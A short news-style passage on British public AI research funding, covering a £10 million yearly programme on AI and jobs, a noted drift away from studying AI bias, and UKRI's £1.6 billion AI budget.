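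Public research programmes sometimes cover subjects that companies neglect. The British plan from October 2026 includes £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs, a subject on which former staff say OpenAI became reluctant to publish. But companies, the International AI Safety Report and the AI Security Institute have all moved away from the subject of bias. A British researcher studying discrimination by AI systems would probably have to apply to the general research funder, UKRI. It has £1.6 billion for AI over four years, but its strategy favours areas where it thinks Britain can lead the world.
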